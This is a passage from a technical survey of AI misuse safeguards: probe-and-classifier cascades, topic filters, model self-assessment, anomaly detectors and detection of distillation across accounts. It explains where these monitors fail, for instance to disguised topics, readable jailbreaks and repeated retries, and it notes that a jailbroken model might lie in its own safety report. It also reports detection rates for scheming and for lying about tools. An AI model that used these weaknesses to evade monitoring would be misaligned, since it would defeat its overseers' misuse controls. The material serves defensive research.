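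None of the five attacks got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with a lot of effort and some automated tools. Whether a paid contest finds one therefore depends on the contestants as well as the filter.

### How a probe works

Since the first stage accounted for most of the cascade's cost, the researchers looked for a cheaper replacement and chose a probe. The guarded model computes its activations anyway while it reads and writes, so the probe only has to combine them into a score. For the token at position *t*, the score is

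*z*ₜ = **w** · **a**ₜ + *b*

Here **a**ₜ is the list of activations from every layer of the model at that token, **w** is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Training sets the weights and the constant. A formula called the sigmoid converts the score into a probability of harm:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, a score of 4 to 98%, and a score of −4 to 2%.

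The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, that makes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model, even a small one with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe adds so little computation that Cunningham and colleagues ignore it.

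**Smoothed scores.** Scores for single tokens are erratic, and one misleading spike could stop a harmless response. During training, the researchers therefore replaced each score with the average of the latest 16:

smoothed score = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and the latest scores 8. On its own, the latest token would indicate a 99.97% probability of harm. Averaging all 16 scores gives (8 − 30) ÷ 16, or about −1.4, which corresponds to 20%. If the following tokens also score 8, the average becomes positive after three more, so smoothing delays a correct alarm only briefly. Averaging over 16 tokens worked better than averaging over far fewer or far more. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

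**Weighted loss.** Because the harmless opening of a harmful response inherits the label "harmful", the researchers changed how much each token counts in training. With *s*ₜ as the smoothed score at position *t*, the weight of that position is

weight at *t* = e^(*s*ₜ/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(*s*/τ) over all positions)

The researchers multiply each position's cross-entropy penalty by its weight and add the results to get the total penalty, or loss. The temperature τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

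For a response with only two positions, an opening that scores −4 and a later passage that scores 4, the weights are 0.03% and 99.97%. The penalties come out as follows:

| Label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with these weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 2.02 | 4.02 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the high score in the later passage is a confident false alarm and incurs nearly the full penalty, a strictness that suits streaming. Weighting by the size of the score regardless of its sign would not work, because it would penalize the probe for confidently scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

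### What the probe adds

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information from a model. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT exchanges. Using activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse with fewer layers or without either smoothing or weighting.

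The probe also flagged more harmless science requests than the language-model classifiers did. These false positives would be a serious fault in a filter that refuses requests on its own, but they matter less in a first stage, where a flag leads only to another check. A probe learns from one model's activations, so the developer has to train a new probe for each model.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work for general readers, argues that attackers can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its activations. That is plausible, but the test on stored attacks can't confirm it because the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

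There is better evidence that the probe and the language-model classifiers make different mistakes. The probe's ranking of the stored attacks matched the Haiku classifier's ranking less closely than the two language-model classifiers' rankings matched each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, while averaging the scores of the two language-model classifiers brought only a modest gain. The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, which inflates the results. The effect is probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and Haiku.

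### The final system

Anthropic put these parts together to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores: final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.
4. If the final score is too high, the system refuses the request or stops the response.

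Either the probe or the classifier can change the outcome. If the probe gives a score of 3 and the classifier gives −5, the final score is −0.6, or a 35% probability of harm. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the final score is 2.1, or an 89% probability.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", where the filter scores exchanges without affecting what users receive. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or one request in 2,000, for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what it received.

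When the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of 0.055 × 1, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. This 7.9-fold reduction is close to the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

Attackers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The four systems compare as follows:

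| System | Model it guarded | Computing overhead (older pair = 100%) | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
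| Final system with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The 3.5% is a share of the computing the older filters added, not of the computing needed to run Claude. According to Anthropic's summary, the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The two figures are consistent, since the 2025 filters added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%.

The final system refuses about 500 requests per million, slightly more than the 380 and 360 refused by the two systems before it. The summary reports an 87% drop in refusals because it compares the final system with the 0.38% refusal rate published in 2025. Compared with the older pair in the table, the drop is about a third. The summary also describes these as refusals of harmless requests, but the paper counts every refusal, including any that were justified.

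Counts of 13, 2, 5 and 1 are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the final system were as weak as the cascade before it, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be 48%. If it were as weak as the older pair, that chance would still be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person may spend thousands of attempts refining a single idea, which makes the evidence weaker still.

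The contests also differed. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers the old questions and grading criteria for practice, and increased the top reward to $35,000. The final system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, and the results show no sign of weaker protection, since attackers did not find vulnerabilities in it any faster.

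### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for a subject rather than an attack. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* that the company had added a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" to o3 and o4-mini to detect prompts about biological and chemical threats. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so its checks are careful but slow.

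By the time GPT-5 was released later that year, a faster check ran before the reasoning monitor. The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes this check as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, the reasoning monitor then judges whether the content is dangerous. According to NeuralTrust's summary, the fast classifier in GPT-5.6 also picks out content related to cybersecurity.

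Topic is easier to judge than intent. A question about growing viruses is about biology whether a student or a terrorist asks it, so the small classifier doesn't have to tell the two apart. It also needs less updating, because new attacks appear much more often than new branches of biology. Anthropic's first stage has to recognise attempts to get harmful information, which is harder. But a topic filter may miss a dangerous exchange whose subject is well disguised, and then the reasoning monitor never checks it.

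The compute required depends heavily on how popular the filtered topic is. Suppose the topic filter uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the reasoning monitor uses 100. If the filter passes on only biology questions, and these make up 2% of traffic, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per exchange. If it also passes on cybersecurity questions, and heavy use by programmers raises the share to 20%, the average rises to 21 units. The monitor accounts for 20 of those, so a more efficient topic filter would hardly help. Defining the topic more narrowly or adding an intermediate check between the two tiers would help more.

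Response filtering and misuse detection matter more as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical capability, and says the company adapted safeguards to each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level above High, and says they have the company's strongest safeguards yet. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also adjusted when these models refuse high-risk requests, because it had seen their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

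An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates why OpenAI keeps separate filters as well as training the model to refuse. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio asked versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards for help with evading biological screening. An early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused, while every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout the assessment.

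After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. The first result suggests the filters were compensating for a gap in the model's training. The test doesn't show how much each tier contributed, or how the filters would perform against someone trying to get past them.

### Self-assessment

A detector can be large and still cheap if most of its work is already done. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports:

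- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm;
- how urgently a person should review it;
- whether Claude refused;
- a one-sentence explanation.

The user doesn't see this assessment, and it does not become part of the conversation that Claude reads on the next turn.

The method takes little extra compute because it reuses the KV cache. As a language model processes and generates text, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token so far. It uses these results to process each new token without reprocessing the earlier text. When Claude finishes a response, the results for the whole conversation are still in the cache, so the system has to process only the instruction and the brief assessment.

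For a conversation of 5,000 tokens, a separate guard model with a 1,000-token policy would have to read 6,000 tokens. If the self-assessment instruction and Claude's answer come to 60 tokens, Claude processes one hundredth as many tokens as the guard model. Even if the guard model needs a twentieth as much computation per token as Claude, it needs about five times as much in total. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at under 2% on real traffic.

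A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the full safety rules to write example assessments, and Anthropic trained Claude to imitate them. Anthropic applied the training loss only to the assessments, so Claude did not also learn to imitate the harmful conversations in the examples. In a further stage, Anthropic rewarded Claude for valid formatting, for correctly identifying violations, their categories and any refusal, and for priority scores close to those of Claude Mythos Preview.

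Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model working from instructions, so these percentages measure agreement with another model. Misuse that both models miss does not lower them.

More capable models do better at this. In a test of four model sizes described by 凤凰网, the smallest flagged about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again with 1% false positives. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of those harms hardly fell, which is an advantage over a conventional classifier. This suggests that Claude relies on its general understanding of harm as well as on the training examples.

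A false-positive rate of 1% is far too high for automatic blocking, though. Anthropic's final cascade refuses only 0.05% of traffic in total. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of flags would be correct. The priority score helps reviewers find the serious cases among the flagged conversations.

Self-assessment also did poorly when Anthropic tested it as a live filter. According to 凤凰网, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages the filter blocked and keep trying others. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where an attacker gets no such feedback. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation and sends the safety team any account with several high-priority flags in one day. One search found more than 100,000 serious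 violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to NCMEC.

Self-assessment is a concern because the model judging the conversation has just taken part in it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that small moderation models may understand less but are isolated from whatever led the main model to cooperate. If a jailbreak gets Claude to treat a harmful request as legitimate research, Claude may describe it that way in the assessment too.

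A model may recognise in review what it missed while answering, because reviewing a request is a different task from agreeing to it. The published detection rates do not show how often this happens after a successful jailbreak, because they cover all flagged conversations, including those in which Claude refused. A model that deliberately misled a user could also lie in its report.

Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer alongside its other classifiers. Zhang and colleagues say it has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and has helped to improve those classifiers. The combination protects better when the layers fail on different cases. If self-assessment misses 22% of harmful conversations and another check misses 10%, the two together miss 2.2% when their errors are independent, but as many as 10% when the same tricks work on both. A separate classifier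 that was never given the attacker's arguments as instructions is more likely to fail independently. O'Shei expects businesses to pair the model's self-checks with fixed controls that its own reasoning cannot override.

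## Detecting an unusual single request or response

To catch harms that no classifier was trained on, a provider can build an anomaly detector from harmless messages alone:

1. A program turns each message in a large sample of harmless traffic into numbers.
2. It works out where those numbers usually lie, and this becomes the baseline.
3. It converts each new message in the same way and flags the message if it lies too far from the baseline.

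Researchers call this one-class detection, because all the examples belong to one class, or out-of-distribution detection.

The threshold can also be set from harmless traffic. FrameShield, a detector described in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), learns from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt that scores beyond the 95th percentile. It should therefore flag about 5% of similar harmless prompts. The share of harmful prompts it detects depends on how unusual those prompts are.

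### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of *t* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ) ÷ *t*)

If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as if the model had to guess among ten equally likely tokens each time. If every token has a probability of 0.0001, as in a string of random characters, the perplexity is 10,000.

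Perplexity filters attracted attention in 2023, after researchers showed that a program could find meaningless strings that made models answer harmful requests. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 prompts containing such strings and scored them with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts, especially short ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English, scored ten times higher than the attacks.

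The attack prompts were long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. This removed most of the false alarms but required examples of attacks to train on. In the final test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, which had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. All of those requests passed, and the filter flagged only text with higher perplexity. It caught practically all the machine-made attacks.

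A second version scored each run of ten tokens separately, because a short strange passage can have little effect on the average for a whole text. If 80 tokens have a probability of 0.1 and 20 have a probability of 0.0001, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 40. The first version wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the second about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that discards what it flags.

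Attacks have since become more readable. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests with malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as emails. In the email test on Gemini 2.5, two methods that searched for natural wording succeeded 54% and 41% of the time, while one that searched among random tokens succeeded 4% of the time. A perplexity filter works best against the random-token method, which was already the least successful of the three.

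Newer detectors use perplexity in other ways. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes judging individual tokens instead of whole prompts. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained the scoring model on complete safe conversations, so a high score means that a conversation differs from normal exchanges, not just from normal English.

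### Distance in embedding space

An anomaly detector looks for texts whose embeddings are far from those of normal texts, rather than close to those of known bad texts as a signature filter does.

The simplest measure is the average distance to the *K* nearest normal messages:

score = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_K) ÷ *K*

If the three nearest messages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 away, the score is 0.3. This method suits traffic that falls into separate groups, such as recipes and computer code, because a message only has to be near a few others to count as normal.

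Mahalanobis distance instead summarises normal traffic by its average and by how its numbers vary together:

distance = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

Here **x** is the new embedding, **μ** is the average of the normal embeddings, and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each number in the embeddings varies and how closely each pair of numbers varies together.

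Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. In normal traffic both average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If *u* and *v* are a message's deviations from the two averages, the formula becomes

distance = √((*u*² − 1.6*uv* + *v*²) ÷ 0.36)

One new message has the embedding (7, 7) and another has (7, 3). In a straight line, both are 2.83 from the average. Their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

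- For (7, 7), the deviations are 2 and 2, and the distance is √((4 − 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36), or 2.1.
- For (7, 3), the deviations are 2 and −2, and the distance is √((4 + 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36), or 6.3.

If normal messages follow a bell curve, about 11% of them lie at least as far from the average as the first message, and about two in a billion lie at least as far as the second. A threshold of 2.45, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%, flags only the second message.

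*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. In a randomly chosen pair of one safe and one toxic text, the toxic one had the greater Mahalanobis distance 94% of the time and the greater straight-line distance 73% of the time.

Real embeddings often have about 1,000 numbers, so an unusual value in one of them can go unnoticed. If 1,024 numbers vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal message averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A message that is six standard deviations out on one number and ordinary on the rest adds only about 35 to the squared distance, well within normal variation. With 25 numbers, the average is 25 and the standard deviation is about 7, so the same message would stand out.

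### Distance in the guarded model's activations

A provider can make the same measurements on the activations of the model it guards. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the activations change from one layer to the next. It subtracts the average change on clean data from each number, divides by the standard deviation, and combines the results:

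score = √(*r*₁² + *r*₂² + … + *r*ₙ²)

This is Mahalanobis distance without the correlations, which avoids a covariance matrix of nearly 17 million entries for a layer with 4,096 activations. But this score would not distinguish the two messages in the two-number example, because it would be 2.83 for both. *TrajGuard* (2026) keeps the correlations but first reduces the activations to fewer numbers. It also measures the distance from malicious examples, so it is not a one-class detector.

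Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tried to find the few numbers that matter. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. In some of their models, about 100 of 16,384 features were active on average. They sorted harmless examples into 50 to 200 clusters and compared each new message with the nearest cluster.

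One version of their detector uses the features that are most often active in harmless traffic. Another learns a selection for each cluster and measures how poorly those features reproduce the original activations. Each detector learned from the safe part of a collection of about 206,000 safe examples per model. The harmful test data covered requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. The table gives average detection rates at a false-positive rate of 5%, along with those of a probe trained on harmful examples as well:

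| Guarded model | Mahalanobis distance | Most common features | Learned features | Probe trained on harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 26% | 29% | 36% | 88% |
| Ministral 8B | 46% | 68% | 69% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 46% | 45% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% | 43% | 58% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42% | 54% | 72% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64% | 26% | 64% | 94% |

The probe is far better when labelled examples of the harm are available. Its advantage may not carry over to new kinds of harm, since *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar data.

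The best one-class detector varies from model to model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested several distance measures on activations and likewise found none that worked for every model and task. A provider would therefore have to retest its detector whenever it replaced the guarded model.

Detectors aimed only at jailbreaks can do better. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector that tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. On Llama 2 7B, it detected 95% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that looked malicious. A jailbreak has to push the model out of its usual behaviour, so it probably leaves a more unusual trace than a plain harmful request.

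### Unusual but harmless

All these detectors rely on the assumption that harmful messages are unusual and most harmless ones are not. Sommer and Paxson's concerns about network anomaly detectors also apply here, and recent tests quantify them.

Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili. A guard model combined with a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them, at a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The guard model alone flagged none. The combination flagged 10.9% when it used perplexity instead of Mahalanobis distance.

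The topic or format can have the same effect as the language. Chen and colleagues tested their common-features detector on two harmless datasets it had not learned from, one of sentence-completion questions and one of ordinary requests for help. The threshold allowed 5% false positives on familiar traffic, but the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new messages, depending on which model it guarded. It flagged between 0% and 30% of all the harmful test messages pooled together. On five of the six models, it flagged a larger share of the new harmless messages than of the harmful ones.

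A small labelled sample corrected most of this. Chen and colleagues used 1% of the harmful messages and 1% of the new harmless ones, about 540 items, to adjust the scores separately for each cluster. The false-positive rate on the new harmless data fell to at most 4.1%. This worked because the harmful messages and the new harmless ones were mostly in different clusters. But the sample came from the same datasets as the test, so the result applies only to a new use that the provider has already noticed. When a customer launches a product for, say, patent lawyers, the detector may raise false alarms before the provider notices the new use.

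### Harmful but ordinary

Ganguly and colleagues built a nearest-neighbour detector from about 40,000 safe prompts, using three embedding models. In a test on offensive social-media posts, its better version caught 95% of them while wrongly flagging only 2% of safe prompts. It did much worse on XSTest, where many of the dangerous requests are short and plainly worded. To catch 95% of the dangerous requests in that test, it had to flag more than 80% of the safe prompts.

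The test itself may partly explain the good result. The harmful items were social-media posts and the safe ones were instructions to AI assistants, so a detector could score well by telling posts from instructions. A harmless post might have looked just as unusual. When Ganguly and colleagues instead used preferred and rejected responses from one dataset as the safe and harmful examples, no method did much better than chance. They point out that the supposedly safe responses contained a lot of toxic language, which makes this test unusually hard.

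*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) presents a detector that represents each request by the probabilities the guarded model assigns to certain first words of its answer. By this measure, harmful requests form a tight cluster and harmless ones vary widely, which is the reverse of the usual assumption. The detector therefore stores only harmful examples and flags requests close to them.

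An ordinary request for malware resembles thousands of legitimate programming requests. It is harmful because of what the program would do, and a request's distance from normal traffic does not measure that.

### Choosing what a better check should examine

Even a weak detector can be useful as the first stage of a cascade. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and an anomaly detector flags half of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 1% of its flags are correct, which rules out automatic blocking. But if a careful reviewing model can check 20,000 of every million messages, a random sample of that size from all messages would contain about 20 harmful ones, while one from the flagged messages would contain about 200.

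A trained classifier would select familiar harms more accurately, so an anomaly score is most useful for messages that the classifier might pass. Feng and colleagues tested this by training guard models on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of bad behaviour by an AI model. They then added a weighted anomaly score:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce detection of familiar harms. The table gives detection rates for a guard based on Gemma 2 9B, at a false-positive rate of 1% on familiar traffic:

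| Behaviour missing from the training data | Guard alone | With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Answering jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Hiding the use of software tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

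The published average rises from 38.8% to 45.7%, but that average includes a test set of familiar harms. For the seven unfamiliar behaviours alone, the average rises from about 31% to 39%. The benefit also depends on the model, since the same addition to a guard based on Gemma 2 27B raises the published average by only 0.4 points.

Nearly all the improvement came from four behaviours. In the tool-use cases, only a few tokens are unusual, and averaging perplexity over the whole conversation dilutes their effect. The combined detector could still barely detect insecure code, even though the training data contained nothing like it.

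The extra check need not slow a service much. Ganguly and colleagues ran their detector every 20 tokens as a model generated text, which increased running time by 1.5% to 6%. They suggest using the detector as a screen and sending borderline cases to a model that can reason about intent. Jain and colleagues had already recommended passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of discarding them. Chen and colleagues advise against using one-class detectors on their own.

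Reviewers can also reduce later false alarms by adding confirmed harmless messages to the baseline. After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations, the false-positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no loss in average detection.

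## Detecting unusual patterns across many requests and accounts

Detectors that evaluate one request at a time are unlikely to catch a malware request split into pieces, because each piece looks like ordinary programming. Evaluating the pieces together can work much better, because small shifts in the same direction add up over many requests while random variation mostly cancels out.

### Why a group reveals more than a single request

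A detector might give normal requests scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while requests from a distillation campaign score 0.1 higher on average. A threshold that flags 5% of normal requests would then flag only about 6% of the campaign's, so a flag on a single request would be very weak evidence of distillation.

The average of *n* independent scores varies less than one score does. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is 1/√*n*. Measured in standard errors, the campaign's average lies this far from normal:

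distance = 0.1 ÷ (1/√*n*) = 0.1 × √*n*

The distance is 1 standard error for a group of 100 requests and 5 for a group of 2,500. With groups of 2,500, a threshold of 3 standard errors flags about 98% of the campaign's groups and about one in 740 normal groups.

These figures assume that the scores are independent, which is rarely true of requests from one customer. A tax adviser may ask about tax all day. If any two scores from the same normal account have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of that account's average becomes

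standard error = √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*)

With 2,500 requests and a correlation of only 0.01, the standard error is 0.102 instead of 0.02, and the distance shrinks from 5 to about 1. Collecting more requests from the account would hardly help, because the standard error never falls below √0.01, or 0.1. A useful detector therefore has to find differences larger than those between honest customers, or combine several kinds of evidence.

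### Signals that connect requests

Volume is the easiest signal to measure. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business.

Timing can link accounts that each send very little traffic. Suppose a million accounts start work at a random minute every day, each independently of the others. The chance that two particular accounts start in the same minute three days running is 1 in 1,440³, or about 1 in 3 billion. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 170 pairs would match by chance. Scheduled programs, many of which start exactly on the hour, would add far more matches. Hundreds of accounts that keep starting and stopping together are much stronger evidence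 of coordination than any single pair.

Repeated prompt templates are another clue. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic treats it as a sign of distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Repetition within one account is much weaker evidence, since many applications put the same instructions at the top of every request.

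Distillers also tend to concentrate on a few valuable skills, such as coding. One way to measure this is the effective number of topics:

effective number = exp(−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …))

Each *p* is the share of an account's requests on one topic. An account that divides its requests equally among ten topics scores 10, while one with 91% of its requests on a single topic and 1% on each of nine others scores about 1.6. The tax adviser would also score low, so a low score is more suspicious when many supposedly unrelated accounts concentrate on the same topics.

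Payment and network details can show that accounts are related. A program can link any two accounts that share a payment card, device or internet address. Accounts linked directly or through other accounts form a group, and a detector can examine the group's requests together. This method can group unrelated accounts when many people share the same detail. A university network might connect thousands of strangers, so a shared card should count for more than a shared address.

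### Early detectors for sequences of requests

Researchers first built detectors of this kind for image classifiers. In 2019, Mika Juuti and colleagues described PRADA, which was designed to catch model extraction, in which someone copies a model by collecting its answers. For each new image from an account, PRADA measured the distance to the most similar earlier image. In ordinary use, these distances roughly followed a bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time relied on artificial images, which produced a different distribution. PRADA used a standard statistical test to flag accounts whose distances fit a bell curve poorly. It detected all the attacks its developers tried, with no false alarms.

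Blacklight, which Huiying Li, Shawn Shan and colleagues published in 2022, detected attackers who sent a classifier many slightly altered versions of one picture to find a version it would mislabel. It hashed overlapping segments of each picture, kept a few of the hashes as a fingerprint, and looked for earlier pictures whose fingerprints contained many of the same hashes. It compared pictures from all accounts, so opening a new account did not help the attacker. Blacklight detected all eight attacks in its developers' tests, often after only a few pictures.

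Neither method transfers easily to text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested PRADA's original rule on requests to language models. The rule flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not help distinguish attackers from harmless users.

### Comparing a window with normal traffic

Liu and colleagues proposed comparing whole windows of text requests with normal traffic instead. Their detector uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which measures how different two collections are. It first converts every request into an embedding. The similarity of two embeddings **x** and **y** is

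*k*(**x**, **y**) = exp(−|**x** − **y**|² ÷ 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Liu and colleagues based σ on the median distance between harmless requests, then averaged the results for four values of σ so that the outcome did not depend on a single value.

For a harmless reference batch of *m* requests and a window of *n* requests, the squared statistic is

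MMD² = [sum of *k* over pairs within the batch] ÷ *m*(*m* − 1) + [sum of *k* over pairs within the window] ÷ *n*(*n* − 1) − 2 × [sum of *k* between batch and window] ÷ *mn*

The first two sums count each pair in both orders and leave out comparisons of a request with itself. Each term is an average similarity, with the last one doubled. If the average similarity is 0.40 within the reference batch, 0.60 within the window and 0.35 between them, MMD² is 0.40 + 0.60 − 0.70, or 0.30. If the window came from the same traffic as the batch, all three averages would be about 0.40 and MMD² would be about 0. Repeated templates increase MMD² by raising the similarity within a window, and an unusual subject increases it by lowering the window's similarity to normal traffic.

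The threshold requires no examples of attacks:

1. The researchers put 80% of the harmless requests in a reference pool and kept the other 20% for testing.
2. They computed MMD² between pairs of batches from the pool, using 1,000 samples for calibration.
3. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values.
4. To judge a new window, the detector compares it with 20 batches from the pool and averages the results. It flags the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

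In the tests, a threshold at the 95th percentile flagged only 0.3% of harmless windows, compared with the 5% or so that might be expected. This is probably because the last step averages 20 comparisons, and an average varies less than the individual comparisons used to set the threshold.

The tests used fourteen pairs of attack and normal traffic. The attack requests came from four published extraction methods and consisted of medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts or text from Wikipedia. Normal traffic included medical conversations with ChatGPT, film reviews and news articles. Each window contained 1,500 requests, and the researchers varied the share that came from the attacker. They also adapted six older detectors to the same task. The table shows three of them: PRADA, SEAT, which looks for very similar pairs of requests, and Mahalanobis distance, which scores each request separately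 and then combines the scores.

| Detector | Harmless windows flagged | Flagged at 5% attack requests | At 10% | At 25% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
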